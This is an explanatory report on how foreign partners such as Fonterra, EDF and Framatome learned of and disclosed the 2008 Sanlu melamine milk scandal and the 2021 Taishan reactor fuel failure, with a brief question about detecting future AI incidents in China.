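# Foreign business partners and the exposure of incidents in China: contaminated milk in 2008, the Taishan reactor in 2021, and AI

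## What happened in the two cases, and who were the foreign partners?

A foreign partner is a company based outside China that owns part of a Chinese business, supplies it, hosts its computing or finances it. Through that work, foreign partners sometimes learn of an accident or a fraud before the Chinese public does. Two cases are well documented. In 2008 the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra learned that Sanlu, a Chinese milk company it partly owned, was selling infant formula that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. In 2021 the French nuclear company Framatome asked the US government for permission to help with damaged fuel at the Taishan nuclear power plant in southern China, and the request reached the press.

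### Sanlu's infant formula

Sanlu, based in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, was China's top producer of milk powder. In 2008 infants who had drunk its formula developed kidney stones, and some developed kidney failure, because suppliers had put melamine into the milk. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a paper by World Health Organization staff, reports that the Chinese Health Ministry had counted 294,000 affected children by 1 December 2008, of whom 51,900 went to hospital and six died. Investigators found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers, so Sanlu was not the only source. The ministry's count was far higher than earlier ones, which had covered only children treated in hospital, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ. It may still be too low. Doctors screened one group of 2,085 children and found stones in 17%, but only a quarter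 of those had symptoms, so many parents would have had no reason to see a doctor.

Melamine got into the milk because of the way laboratories measure protein. The common tests measure nitrogen, which makes up a fairly constant share of protein (about 16% by mass), and the laboratory multiplies the result by a fixed factor, 6.38 for milk, to estimate protein. The method works as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine is 67% nitrogen by mass, according to the International Risk Governance Council's case study *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), so each gram of it shows up as more than four grams of protein. At the highest level that inspectors reported in Sanlu's products, 2,563 milligrams per kilogram, melamine would have raised the measured protein by about 11 grams per kilogram of powder.

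That made it useful to anyone who wanted to sell watered-down milk. According to Gossner and colleagues, people at the milk-collecting stations between the farms and the processors diluted raw milk, then added melamine to hide the missing protein. IRGC traces part of the incentive to an earlier scandal. In 2004, 13 babies died in China after drinking formula made of starch and sugar, and the government responded with strict nutrition requirements. Protein was expensive, and producers looked for cheaper ways to appear to meet the required level.

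Many in the trade also thought melamine harmless. Producers of animal feed had used it for years, and the few studies suggested low toxicity, although contaminated pet food from China had killed at least 1,000 cats and dogs in the United States in 2007. Infants turned out to be especially vulnerable because they have more uric acid in their bodies than adults, which combines with melamine to form stones, and because many of them eat almost nothing but formula. Gossner and colleagues estimate that babies on the most affected brand took in 40 to 120 times the daily amount of melamine that experts consider tolerable.

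### The fuel at Taishan 1

Taishan 1, in Guangdong province about 140 kilometres west of Hong Kong, was the first French-designed EPR reactor to supply power to a grid. In June 2021 CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021) revealed that Framatome had warned the US Department of Energy of an "imminent radiological threat" at the plant. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that radiation around the plant was normal, as Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021) reported. China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, then said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods probably had damaged cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Nobody reported any harm to the public, and according to Quartz, the International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication that a radiological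 event had occurred. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July to replace the damaged fuel and reconnected it to the grid in August 2022.

A fuel rod is a long, thin metal tube, called the cladding, packed with ceramic uranium pellets. Taishan 1 holds 241 bundles of 265 rods each, or 63,865 rods. Uranium atoms in the pellets split, which releases heat and leaves lighter, mostly radioactive elements. Water flows past the rods and carries the heat away through a closed loop called the primary circuit. The cladding has to let the heat out while keeping the radioactive material in.

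If the cladding cracks or wears through, some of that material gets into the water. The substances most likely to escape are iodine, caesium and the noble gases krypton and xenon, which barely react with anything, according to the trade outlet World Nuclear News in *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. Operators monitor the water continuously for these substances, so a rise in noble gases is an early sign that some cladding has failed, but it does not show exactly which rods are damaged. At Taishan, engineers had to shut the reactor down to find out whether the broken rods were all in one bundle, World Nuclear News reported in *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*.

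The walls of the primary circuit and the containment building around it are two more barriers beyond the cladding, so gas can leak from a rod into the cooling water without leaking from the plant. This is why the word "leak" caused so much confusion in June 2021. The Chinese regulator insisted that gas had leaked only into the water. But an EDF spokesman, in a news-agency report on SpaceWar, said that the plant had collected and treated the gases and then released them into the air within authorised limits.

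### Shareholders and suppliers

Three foreign companies matter in these two cases, and their positions differed.

| Company | Chinese business | Role | Share | Main source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonterra (New Zealand) | Sanlu | Equity partner | 43% | Three of seven board seats |
| EDF (France) | Taishan operating company | Equity partner | 30% | Its rights as a shareholder |
| Framatome (France) | Taishan operating company | Supplier | None | Design, fuel and maintenance work |

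An equity partner owns shares in the Chinese business and may hold seats on its board. Fonterra bought into Sanlu for 864 million yuan, then about US$107 million, in a deal it announced in December 2005. Three Fonterra representatives would join Sanlu's seven-member board, and one senior Fonterra manager would join its executive team (Fonterra, 2005). Chinese owners kept the rest of the company. Sanlu had once belonged to the state, but by 2006, according to the NZ Herald, private investors and employees held part of it. Fonterra's directors could therefore expect to receive the same information as the rest of the board and could argue their position, but the other four directors could outvote them.

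EDF, the French electricity utility, was in a similar position at Taishan. A joint venture owns and operates the plant. According to EDF's announcement of the reactor's start, *Taishan 1, world's first EPR connected to the grid* (GlobeNewswire, 2018), the state-owned group China General Nuclear (CGN) holds 51% of the venture, EDF 30% and a utility from Guangdong province 19%. *Chinese EPR experiences 'performance issue'* (World Nuclear News) reports that when the gas build-up became news, EDF used its right as a shareholder to ask for an extraordinary board meeting. It could not order a shutdown, and said itself that the decision belonged to the joint venture.

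Framatome owned no part of the plant. CNN's first report described it as a part-owner, and other outlets repeated this, but the shares belong to EDF, Framatome's main owner. Framatome was a supplier, a company that sells equipment, fuel, chips or services to a Chinese business without running it. In November 2007 the French nuclear group Areva, whose reactor business later took the name Framatome, signed an €8 billion contract. Areva would build two reactors and provide "all the materials and services required to operate" them, World Nuclear News reported in *Areva lands world's biggest ever nuclear power order*. A factory at Romans in France made the first fuel, according to Areva (2013). Framatome later signed an eight-year contract for maintenance, spare parts and engineering (World Nuclear News, *Framatome contracted for Taishan EPR services*).

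A supplier in that position may understand a fault better than the shareholders do, because its engineers designed the part that failed. But it has no vote, and what it sees depends on what its contract covers and what its customer shares. It may also have something to lose if the cause comes out. The Chinese regulator listed manufacturing, transport and loading among the possible factors in fuel rod failures, and Framatome, the company asking for help, had manufactured the fuel. This doesn't show that Framatome's fuel was at fault, but it does mean that a supplier's account of an incident needs the same scrutiny as an operator's.

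Both partnerships also had political backing. China's approval of the Fonterra deal became public during Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao's visit to New Zealand, and Areva signed its contract during French President Nicolas Sarkozy's state visit to China. The French state was also EDF's main owner. So each partner's home government had its own reasons to want the venture to go well, and was the natural place for the partner to turn if it went badly.

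### Local and central authorities

Both cases require a distinction between local authorities, which govern cities and provinces, and the central authorities, meaning the ministries, regulators and leaders in Beijing. Local officials are supposed to report serious incidents upwards, but they may have reasons to delay. Sanlu, for example, was the largest taxpayer in Shijiazhuang and employed close to 10,000 people, so a public scandal threatened the city's revenue and jobs as well as the reputation of its officials.

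News of the contamination stalled at the local level. Sanlu had detected melamine in its products by June 2008 and told the local government in August, but the provincial government did not hear until 9 September, according to information the Chinese authorities gave the World Health Organization's food-safety network, reproduced by Gossner and colleagues. Helen Clark, then prime minister of New Zealand, told reporters that at the local level in China "the inclination is to cover things up", but that Beijing moved very fast once her government had alerted it, the Otago Daily Times reported. Clark was defending Fonterra at the time and had an interest in blaming local officials, but the Chinese authorities' account agrees with hers on the delay.

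At Taishan there was no such gap between local officials and Beijing. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is a central body, CGN is a state-owned group, and the regulator said it had reviewed and approved the limits on noble gas in the reactor's cooling water. A foreign warning could therefore give Beijing little new information about Taishan, though it could still give foreign governments and the public a good deal.

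### How news of an incident travels

In the milk case the news spread in steps that are useful for comparing other incidents. First the foreign partner learns that something is wrong. It presses its Chinese partner, and perhaps local officials, in private, and then tells its home government. Someone tells Beijing, and finally the public finds out. Exposure happens when the news gets past the people trying to contain it, first to Beijing or a foreign government and then to the public. Each step depends on a decision that someone can delay, and the foreign partner controls only the early ones.

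In August 2008, Fonterra urged a recall and then told the New Zealand embassy. The New Zealand government then warned Beijing. At Taishan, the central regulator already had the plant's data. Framatome approached the United States government rather than its own because it needed American permission to share technical help. The public learned of the incident from CNN, which had obtained Framatome's letters, not through an official channel.

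Neither foreign partner was the first to make the problem public. Fonterra disclosed in mid-September what it had known, as Just Food's *Fonterra knew of formula contamination six weeks ago* reported, but Sanlu had already ordered a recall on 11 September. Framatome issued its public statement hours after CNN had asked it for comment. The statement was far milder than the letter to Washington, mentioning only a "performance issue" at a plant operating within its safety parameters. People who relied on the partners' public statements would have learned of both incidents late, and would have had little reason to worry about Taishan.

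Chinese AI companies have foreign partners too. Some rent computing power from foreign cloud and data-centre operators, many have used foreign chips, and some have taken foreign investment. These partners could end up in the same position as Fonterra and Framatome if there were an AI incident, meaning that building, testing or using an AI system caused serious harm or a serious loss of control. But an AI incident might leave no physical evidence like the sick children in 2008 or the gas in Taishan's cooling water, and a chip supplier may not see what its customers do with its chips. If such an incident happened in China and the people responsible tried to contain it, could a foreign partner find out, and would what it knew reach Beijing, a foreign government or the public?

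## What did Fonterra know, and whom did it tell?

Fonterra's three directors on Sanlu's board learned of the melamine on 2 August 2008. New Zealand's ambassador raised it with the central authorities in Beijing on 9 September, 38 days later. On 20 September, when the press and the Green Party were asking why the news had taken so long, New Zealand's foreign ministry published a timeline of the steps in between. The ministry was defending itself, so its account should be read with some care, but *Embassy officials slow to call toxic alert* (O'Sullivan, 2008) reports that Fonterra's chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, accepted it as accurate.

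### From the boardroom to the embassy

*Govt helps Fonterra protect its directors* (Tan and Koubaridis, 2008) reports that directors heard at the 2 August meeting that Sanlu's help line had been taking calls about sick babies since March. China's cabinet, the State Council, later found that Sanlu had received complaints as early as December 2007. Fonterra said it had not known this, according to *Fonterra had not heard of milk revelations* (Hembry and Gibson, 2008). Fonterra therefore learned of the problem about eight months after the first complaints and some two months after Sanlu's tests had found melamine. Its chairman, Henry van der Heyden, called this "frankly appalling" in the company's annual results statement (Fonterra, 2008). Directors depend on managers to bring problems to the board, and Sanlu's managers had not done so.

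The New Zealand government first heard about the problem on 14 August. Someone from Fonterra China informally told an embassy official that a small number of children were sick and that Sanlu appeared to have been receiving milk containing melamine, according to the ministry's timeline in TNT Magazine's *NZ embassy waited for more info on contaminated milk*. NBR's *Sanlu, DCD, Botulism scare* (2013) reported that the conversation took place at a social function.

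Five days later Fonterra China asked the embassy how the Chinese government would respond to notification of a local health issue. The embassy answered that local authorities would normally inform the central government. This was little help to Fonterra, because the local authorities were keeping the matter from their superiors. On 22 August Fonterra told the embassy that Sanlu had a problem with contaminated product, and said it had urged local authorities to order a full recall.

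The remark on 14 August already contained the two most important facts, sick children and melamine. But it was vague about the scale, and Fonterra made no request with it. To O'Sullivan, the timeline also suggested that Fonterra may not have been open with the embassy about having known since 2 August.

### From the embassy to Beijing

Between 23 and 29 August the ambassador, Tony Browne, telephoned the ministry in Wellington to say that Fonterra appeared to have a "sensitive problem". He said the embassy would report formally when it was confident in its information. The embassy sent a report on 31 August, and the ministry received it the next day. Trade Minister Phil Goff met officials on 2 September and asked for more information and a briefing paper. The officials finished the paper on Friday 5 September and sent it to Prime Minister Helen Clark, who said this was the first she had heard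 of the problem, and to other key ministers over the weekend. Ministers met on Monday 8 September and told the embassy to contact the central government. The ambassador and his staff called the relevant agencies the next day.

| Period | Days | Who newly knew at the start of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 14 August | 12 | Fonterra's directors |
| 14 to 31 August | 17 | The New Zealand embassy, informally |
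| 31 August to 5 September | 5 | The foreign ministry, in writing, and soon the trade minister |
| 5 to 9 September | 4 | The prime minister and other senior ministers |

The longest delay was at the embassy, and the shortest was after the prime minister knew. The ministry said it had "insufficient information" at first to send Wellington an authoritative report. *Grim future for milk culprits* (Oliver, 2008) reports that Goff likewise argued that it was not clear early on what the problem was or how far it had spread.

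That is a fair defence of the embassy's silence after a remark at a party, but a weaker one of its silence after 22 August, when it knew that an infant formula maker had contaminated product and that Fonterra, the maker's part-owner, wanted a full recall. The embassy could have passed this to Beijing as an unconfirmed concern, but nobody did so for another 18 days. But Fonterra was giving the diplomats confidential information about talks that were still going on, and a call to Beijing would have bypassed the officials with whom Fonterra was negotiating.

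### The Olympics

Fonterra's pressure for a recall stayed private while the world's press was in Beijing for the Olympic Games, which ran from 8 to 24 August. The company began pressing six days before the Games opened, and its three contacts with the embassy that have dates in the timeline all took place during the Games. The embassy sent its written report a week after the Games closed, and the warning to Beijing followed nine days later.

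On the opening day Bob Major, a Fonterra executive who sat on Sanlu's board, gave an interview in Auckland about the company's Chinese business. He praised China's dynamism and said that the biggest constraint on growth there was the supply of "milk and quality milk". He did not mention the contamination, which he had known about for six days. Fonterra told Hembry and Gibson that it had arranged the interviews before 2 August and wanted to keep its commitment to the journalists.

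The Olympics gave the Chinese side an obvious motive for the delay, and an order that reporters stay away from food safety stories circulated online during the Games. The evidence that the Games influenced Fonterra and the New Zealand government is circumstantial. When a reporter asked Ferrier whether the timing of the Olympics had been a factor, he replied "don't speculate on stuff like this", according to NZ Herald's *Fonterra says somebody sabotaged milk* (2008).

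The columnist Fran O'Sullivan called for an official inquiry in *Clark should order inquiry into poisoned-milk crisis* (O'Sullivan, 2008). She pointed to a precedent from 2004, when Clark's government waited until a visiting Chinese minister had left the country before disclosing that China had refused to issue new import permits for New Zealand meat. New Zealand had also signed a free trade agreement with China earlier in 2008, so it had more to lose than usual from a dispute. But the timing alone can't show whether diplomats held back to avoid a quarrel or were waiting for firmer information.

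### Two kinds of recall

Fonterra could truthfully say that a recall had begun in early August, but it was only a trade recall, in which the manufacturer withdraws stock from distributors and shops. In a public recall, the manufacturer also tells customers that the product is dangerous and that they should stop using it. A trade recall does nothing about the tins of infant formula already in people's kitchens, and parents who hear nothing go on feeding it to their babies every day.

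Ferrier said the board ordered the trade recall on 2 August, and Hembry (2008), in *Fonterra forced to name price with result*, wrote that it began on 6 August. The public recall came on 11 September. The trade recall seems to have been half-hearted. In her column calling for an inquiry, O'Sullivan wrote that Sanlu told some shops the formula was wrongly packaged, and that Wal-Mart and Carrefour did not clear their shelves until Beijing ordered the public recall.

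Fonterra could not order a public recall itself because its directors were in the minority on Sanlu's board and local officials were unwilling. Clark said that Fonterra had been trying for weeks to get an official recall and that the local authorities "would not do it", according to the Financial Times' *Officials knew of tainted baby milk* (2008). In the same report, Ferrier said that Fonterra, as a minority shareholder, could only keep pushing Sanlu, which had to follow its own government's procedures.

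But Fonterra needed nobody's consent to speak publicly. Ferrier argued that doing so on 2 August would have been irresponsible, because the company first had to make sure that Sanlu worked with the Chinese authorities in the normal way (Trevett and Hembry, 2008, *Fonterra*). Van der Heyden added that the problem eventually became public because Fonterra was there. Some outsiders agreed. Henry Chung, a marketing lecturer at Massey University, said that a public recall without Chinese co-operation would have been a serious business mistake, because saving face matters so much in Chinese business (Hembry, 2008, *Fonterra 'did right thing' in milk alert*).

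Ferrier's argument is reasonable for the first few days, when Fonterra could still hope that Sanlu and the city would act, but it gets weaker with every week in which they didn't. Fonterra's executives had debated whether they were right to stay silent. Hembry's suggestion, to tell the New Zealand government on the first day and perhaps leak the news to the press, would have avoided the dilemma.

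### The document on European limits

The evidence most awkward for Fonterra came from the trial of Sanlu's chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, on 31 December 2008. Tian told the court that on 13 August she had received a notification from Fonterra that cited European Union standards and gave 20 milligrams per kilogram as the maximum permitted level of melamine in milk products. *Sanlu ex-boss was aware of tainted milk* (Zhu and Cui, 2009) reports that all the defendants admitted Sanlu then restarted sales of products with up to 10 milligrams per kilogram. According to the indictment, Sanlu produced 72 batches of contaminated infant formula, 904 tonnes in all, between 2 August and 12 September, and sold 69 of them for 48 million yuan, about US$7 million.

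If Sanlu kept to its own ceiling of 10 milligrams per kilogram, these batches were probably much less dangerous than the earlier ones, since the worst reading from its products was about 250 times as high. But that ceiling was ten times the limit that China set for infant formula after the scandal.

Ferrier confirmed that a Fonterra-appointed director had given Tian such a document. He insisted that Fonterra had been "vividly clear" to Sanlu that the only acceptable level was zero, the NZ Herald reported. He said staff were searching all over the world for information about a chemical they knew little about, and the document was one of the things they found. According to *Fonterra in damage control on two fronts* (Tan, 2009), he described it as a provisional European statement, a guideline with no legal force. He also said Fonterra was shocked to learn that Sanlu had sold anything above zero,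 AP's *New Zealand Dairy* reported.

The document may have been a provisional statement that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued in 2007 on melamine in protein-rich ingredients for feed and food. When the NZ Herald looked for a European limit from before the scandal, it found a 2002 directive on plastics that touch food. The directive's figure of 30 milligrams per kilogram was calculated for an adult weighing at least 60 kilograms, so it does not show what is safe for a baby.

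Ferrier said Tian got the document soon after the board heard of the contamination on 2 August, but Tian said it was on 13 August. If Ferrier is right, the document could easily have been part of a hurried exchange of background reading. If Tian is right, it arrived shortly before Sanlu resumed sales, and looks more like an answer to the question of how much melamine Sanlu could allow in its products. Fonterra China would also have sent Tian a European limit the day before it mentioned sick children to the embassy.

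Neither side was a neutral witness. Tian faced a long sentence and had reason to share the blame, and her defence shifted. At the trial she said she had decided not to halt production because she trusted the document. On appeal, her lawyer claimed that the Fonterra-appointed board member had decided to sell, according to JURIST's *China dairy executive appeals life sentence in contaminated milk scandal* (2009). The lawyer named the director as Patrick Kwok, which Fonterra would not confirm (Tan, 2009, *Fonterra's Kwok 'gave advice on melamine'*). The trial court had ruled that Tian authorised the sales, and her appeal failed.

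Fonterra faced possible lawsuits from parents. Ferrier said the company had minutes of phone calls in which it told Sanlu that only zero was acceptable, but he would not release them while Tian might appeal. Van der Heyden said an independent investigation had found that Fonterra acted properly, but he kept the investigation private too, calling this "a commercial decision". Sue Kedgley, a Green member of parliament, asked Fonterra to publish the minutes, since they would settle the matter if they showed what Ferrier said they did. Without them, there is only Fonterra's word that it gave Sanlu a clear warning along with the document.

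Even on Fonterra's version, its directors either did not know that Sanlu had gone back to selling contaminated formula or did not stop it. *Sanlu scandal still tripping up Fonterra* (O'Sullivan, 2009) pointed out that revelations at the trial contradicted assurances by Ferrier and van der Heyden that contaminated production had ended in early August. The error mattered because the public recall of 11 September covered only products made before 6 August, the Financial Times reported. Later batches would have stayed on sale until the authorities extended the recall to everything Sanlu made a few days later.

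### The briefing of 5 September

New Zealand ministers had the same mistaken understanding. The foreign ministry faxed a briefing paper to Clark's home on 5 September, and the paper became public in October 2008 under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. The ministry deleted large parts of the released version, including sections on New Zealand's "international responsibilities" and on how the Chinese authorities had responded to Fonterra's concerns, according to Oliver (2008), in *Gangsters linked to milk scandal*.

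In the parts that survive, officials passed on Fonterra's estimate that the last of the contaminated formula would be "accounted for or consumed" by the middle of September. They concluded that Sanlu and Fonterra had achieved "a similar outcome" to a full recall by other methods. The comparison is strange because babies became ill by consuming the formula. It was also wrong if Sanlu was still making contaminated formula that week, as the indictment alleged.

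The officials had mixed motives. They called the harm to consumers, especially Chinese infants, "the most serious concern". They also warned that the issue would probably become public, and they wanted ministers to minimise the risks to New Zealand's reputation and interests. They gave ministers "defensive talking points" in case journalists asked. Ministers were to describe Sanlu as the victim of illegal attempts to dilute milk, and to say that the problem was happening within China and that Fonterra had done its best. One suggested answer mentioned that Sanlu had widened its testing and hired 200 more people to do it.

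New Zealand does not seem to have warned Beijing only to protect its name. The same paper gave ministers the option of having the embassy approach the Chinese authorities, and they took it at their first meeting. But concern for New Zealand's reputation favoured a warning only because officials expected the story to come out. If they had thought it would stay secret, the same concern could have been a reason to say nothing.

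Clark largely ignored the talking points. She told reporters that her government had blown the whistle and that local officials had refused to allow an official recall, which was not in the ministry's suggested answers.

### Clark's criticism and the directors' safety

In the first days after the news broke, Clark defended Fonterra, saying that it had wanted a recall from the beginning and had "quite properly" come to the government. But within about a week she told a radio station that Fonterra had been "too reactive from the beginning" and had taken too long to speak out, according to NZ Herald's *Fonterra slow to speak on milk scandal* (2008). She accepted that, with hindsight, people could also ask whether the embassy should have acted sooner. Her criticism of Fonterra was fair, but the ministry's timeline had just made her own officials' delay public, which gave her a reason to direct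 attention to the company.

By then Fonterra was also worried about the safety of its directors. Chinese police had detained Tian, and at least two of the three directors had been in China that week. Tan and Koubaridis reported that Goff discussed plans for their safety with Ferrier. Goff said he had seen no suggestion that the Chinese authorities would act against Fonterra's people, but that "you couldn't rule that out", and he promised them legal help if police arrested them. O'Sullivan wrote in her column that this was the government's main concern for 48 hours, until Goff told Ferrier that the danger seemed to have passed.

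In January 2009 Ferrier still would not name the director who had handed over the European document, "in the interest of his safety", although a company spokesman denied that Fonterra feared an arrest. According to *So long, Sanlu* (O'Sullivan, 2009), Fonterra kept Major out of China until Tian's appeal had failed. A company that exposes an incident in China may therefore have to consider the safety of its staff there.

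### What the affair cost Fonterra

On 24 September 2008 Fonterra wrote NZ$139 million off its stake in Sanlu to cover the recall and the loss of the brand, which left about NZ$62 million on its books. It still hoped to recover some value from the factories. Three months later a court in Shijiazhuang declared Sanlu bankrupt at a creditor's request, and Fonterra confirmed in *Sanlu Bankruptcy* (Fonterra, 2008) that it had written off the rest of its investment. The write-offs totalled NZ$201 million, about 1% of the company's revenue of NZ$19.5 billion over the 14 months to July 2008.

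Fonterra lost its investment, but its trade with China grew. By May 2009 it was forecasting sales there of about 160,000 tonnes for the financial year, nearly three times the previous year's, O'Sullivan reported in *So long, Sanlu*. Chinese buyers had turned to foreign milk powder after the scandal, and a fall in world prices also helped. The company gave US$5 million to a Chinese foundation for the care of mothers and infants in rural areas, and van der Heyden shook hands with Premier Wen Jiabao in Beijing. China's leaders appear to have held no lasting grudge about the warning.

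Fonterra also escaped legal liability. Mainland courts had refused to admit any of the parents' civil lawsuits, so in April 2010 a group of parents took their claims to the Small Claims Tribunal in Hong Kong, where Fonterra had a subsidiary (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Sanlu lawsuits (re tainted milk in China)*, 2010). They argued that Fonterra, as a major shareholder, had known about the melamine and shared responsibility for their children's illness. The four claims totalled only about HK$84,000 (NZ$16,000), according to the NZ Herald's *Melamine claim rejected*.

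The tribunal dismissed the claims in late May. The adjudicator, Ada Yim, ruled that the case belonged in mainland courts and that Fonterra, as a minority shareholder, had no control over how Sanlu made and distributed its formula, according to AP's *Hong Kong Rejects Tainted Milk Lawsuits*. Neither ground required her to decide whether Fonterra should have spoken sooner. One of the parents, Chen Lu, had told the tribunal that children died because of Fonterra's delay, which the company's lawyer denied had occurred. The parents' lawyer, Peng Jian, said that the ruling might be sound in theory but that the mainland courts were of little use to his clients in practice. The tribunal reviewed the case in August 2010 and rejected it again.

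## Did New Zealand's warning bring the milk scandal into the open?

On 15 September 2008, four days after Sanlu's public recall, Prime Minister Helen Clark claimed credit for her government. She told a breakfast television programme that once New Zealand "blew the whistle in Beijing", a "very heavy hand" came down on the local authorities, according to AFP's *New Zealand blew whistle on tainted China milk powder* (2008). Human Rights Watch (2008) went further, writing that China's state-controlled media broke the story only after New Zealand had demanded that China go public. The New York Times's *Despite Warnings, China's Regulators Failed to Stop Tainted Milk* (2008) also credited the exposure to New Zealand's contact with Beijing.

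These claims go further than Clark's. The embassy's call to Beijing on 9 September was private, and neither Fonterra nor the New Zealand government spoke publicly until after the recall. The call could therefore have brought the scandal into the open only by getting Chinese officials to act or to let Chinese journalists publish. By then, Chinese parents, doctors and health officials had been sending warnings for months, some to the central authorities.

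### Warnings from parents and doctors

Sanlu received its first complaints in December 2007, and State Council investigators found that it ran no tests until June 2008, according to China Daily's *Sanlu lied, hidding facts for months* (2008). But The New York Times reported that the company had hired outside firms to test its powder by March. Either way, Sanlu told the public nothing, and in May it made a much-publicised gift of formula worth $1.25 million to infants orphaned or displaced by the Sichuan earthquake.

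One father, Wang Yuanping, contacted Sanlu in February because his daughter's urine turned thick and yellow whenever she drank the formula. He suspected the powder was counterfeit. Sanlu asked him for a sample and confirmed that the powder was its own, but refused to give him the test results, which it called a "business secret". Officials in his home town in Zhejiang province told him to pay for expensive tests himself. On 21 May he described all this on Tianya, a popular internet forum.

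On 30 June a mother in Hunan province wrote to the central quality regulator, the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine. Her letter, which appeared on the regulator's website, described a growing number of infants with kidney stones at a local children's hospital and named Sanlu's formula. She asked for a recall, a media announcement and medical checks for the babies. The regulator replied that it would investigate only if it received more information, according to South China Morning Post's *Complaints were received in June but nothing was done* (2008). In late July a urologist used the same website to report kidney stones in children who had drunk Sanlu's formula. Global Voices (2008) reported that the only answer was advice to go to the health department.

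Local inspection offices told parents who brought in samples that the powder met national standards. If the inspectors ran the usual protein tests, the melamine would have helped the powder pass. The regulator had also exempted the largest dairy companies from routine inspection, and in May it reported that 99% of dairy companies had passed safety inspections for infant formula.

The health authorities were getting warnings too. A military hospital in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province in the north-west, admitted its first infant with kidney stones on 28 June and had seen 14 by early September. Xinhua's *Milk powder blamed for babies' kidney stones* (2008) reported that the hospital's chief urologist, who had 22 years of experience, said babies rarely got kidney stones. On 16 July Gansu's health bureau reported the unusual number of cases to the Health Ministry in Beijing. The bureau's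 spokesman, Yang Jingke, later said that all the babies had taken the same brand and that the ministry had promised to investigate. Six days after the bureau's report, an eight-month-old girl in Gansu died. She was the second known victim, and the first was also from Gansu, according to China Daily's *6,244 infants sickened by tainted milk, 3 dead* (2008).

By the end of July the quality regulator had heard twice that Sanlu's formula might be making children ill, and the Health Ministry had a provincial government's report of an outbreak. Neither seems to have known the cause. At the Gansu bureau's press conference on 11 September, covered by the state news agency Xinhua, Yang said that he could not yet confirm a direct link between the stones and the formula (朱 and 王, 2008, *甘肃59名婴儿患肾结石*). The bureau had sent samples to national laboratories and was still waiting for results.

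### The ban on food safety stories

Journalists also knew about the sick children in July. Fu Jianfeng, an editor at the newspaper Southern Weekend, wrote on his blog that his paper had discovered cases that month. He realised that it was "a large public health disaster" but could not send reporters so close to the Olympics. He wrote that all he could do was ring his friends and tell them not to give their children Sanlu's powder.

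A television station in Hunan broadcast a report on 24 July that showed packets of Sanlu formula but did not name the company. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, noted that before September the media wrote only that "certain brands" had problems.

In July, the Communist Party's propaganda department had given editors a 21-point order on covering the Olympics, and its eighth point put "all food safety issues" off limits. *Propaganda Officials Issue 21 Restrictions on Domestic Coverage of Olympics* (2008), from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reproduced parts of an English translation that the Sydney Morning Herald had published. Wang Wei, a vice-president of the Beijing Olympic committee, denied that the order existed. But mainland reporters had described it to the South China Morning Post, and Fu's account of his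 own newsroom fits it.

The restrictions predated the July order. In November 2007 the propaganda department listed food safety among the topics bringing China bad publicity abroad, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Central Propaganda Department Restricts Reporting on Air Quality, Food Safety* (2008). Officials were also increasingly aware that foreign correspondents took story ideas from the Chinese press. Keeping a story out of Chinese newspapers therefore made foreign newspapers less likely to find it.

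The ban was especially harmful because the evidence was spread across several provinces. Without national coverage, a hospital with a dozen sick babies could not tell that other hospitals had similar cases, and few parents would connect their child's illness with a complaint on a forum.

Sanlu's publicity continued as usual. On 6 August scores of newspapers and websites ran a story by the company's head of public relations about an award it had received. Bandurski found that on 1 September, ten days before the public recall, two official newspapers in Hebei carried an article about a science prize for Sanlu under the byline of another of its publicists. China Digital Times' *Milk Powder Contamination Discovered in August But Made Public Now?* (2008) recounted that the state broadcaster CCTV had shown a programme the year before praising the 1,100 tests that Sanlu's formula supposedly went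 through.

### Sanlu's letter to the city

On 2 August, the day Fonterra's directors learned of the melamine, Sanlu wrote to the Shijiazhuang city government. It asked the city to "increase control and co-ordination of the media" to create "a good environment" for recalling the company's products, Reuters reported. The letter became public because a city spokesman, Wang Jianguo, described it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Sanlu must have meant the quiet trade recall.

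Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University, concluded that the city had "obviously complied" and that this was why the press had been silent. It is plausible that the city complied, but this can't explain why Southern Weekend held back in July, because Sanlu sent its letter in August. A city government in Hebei also had little power over newspapers in Guangzhou or Shanghai. The propaganda department's order better explains the national silence.

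The city's own failure was to keep the news from the province for more than five weeks. Fonterra had approached the city as well as Sanlu, and a Fonterra spokeswoman said this was the established procedure, according to the South China Morning Post's *Officials 'knew of tainted milk for a month'*. In a public apology, the city said it "did not entirely comprehend" the problem and "did not fully estimate the consequences". That is hard to reconcile with the letter it had received about contaminated infant formula, in which the manufacturer asked for help with the press.

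### From 8 to 11 September

After months in which warnings led nowhere, almost everything happened within four days.

| Date | Officials and Sanlu | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 September | New Zealand ministers tell their embassy to contact Beijing. By Hebei's account, Shijiazhuang reports to the province. | |
| Tuesday 9 September | The embassy calls Beijing. The quality regulator opens an inquiry. By the State Council's account, Shijiazhuang reports to the province and the central authorities. | First reports of the Gansu cases |
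| Wednesday 10 September | Gansu's health bureau says it is investigating Sanlu's formula. Sanlu blames counterfeiters. | Xinhua reports the cases in the morning without naming the brand, and names it in the afternoon. |
| Thursday 11 September | The Health Ministry says it strongly suspects melamine in Sanlu's formula. Sanlu announces a public recall. | The Oriental Morning Post and China Daily name Sanlu. |

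The date of the city's report poses the biggest problem for Clark's claim. Hebei's vice-governor, Yang Chongyong, said the province received it on 8 September, the day before the embassy called, but the State Council's investigators gave the date as 9 September. Both could be right if the province heard on the 8th and the central authorities on the 9th. But if the city sent its report on the 9th, it could have been responding to questions from Beijing that the embassy's call had prompted.

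The quality regulator gave the Gansu cases as the reason for its inquiry, which it said had started on the Tuesday, when they emerged, according to Xinhua's *Quality watchdog investigates suspected milk powder* (2008). The regulator did not mention New Zealand, but it would have been embarrassing to admit that it had needed a foreign diplomat to tell it about Chinese milk.

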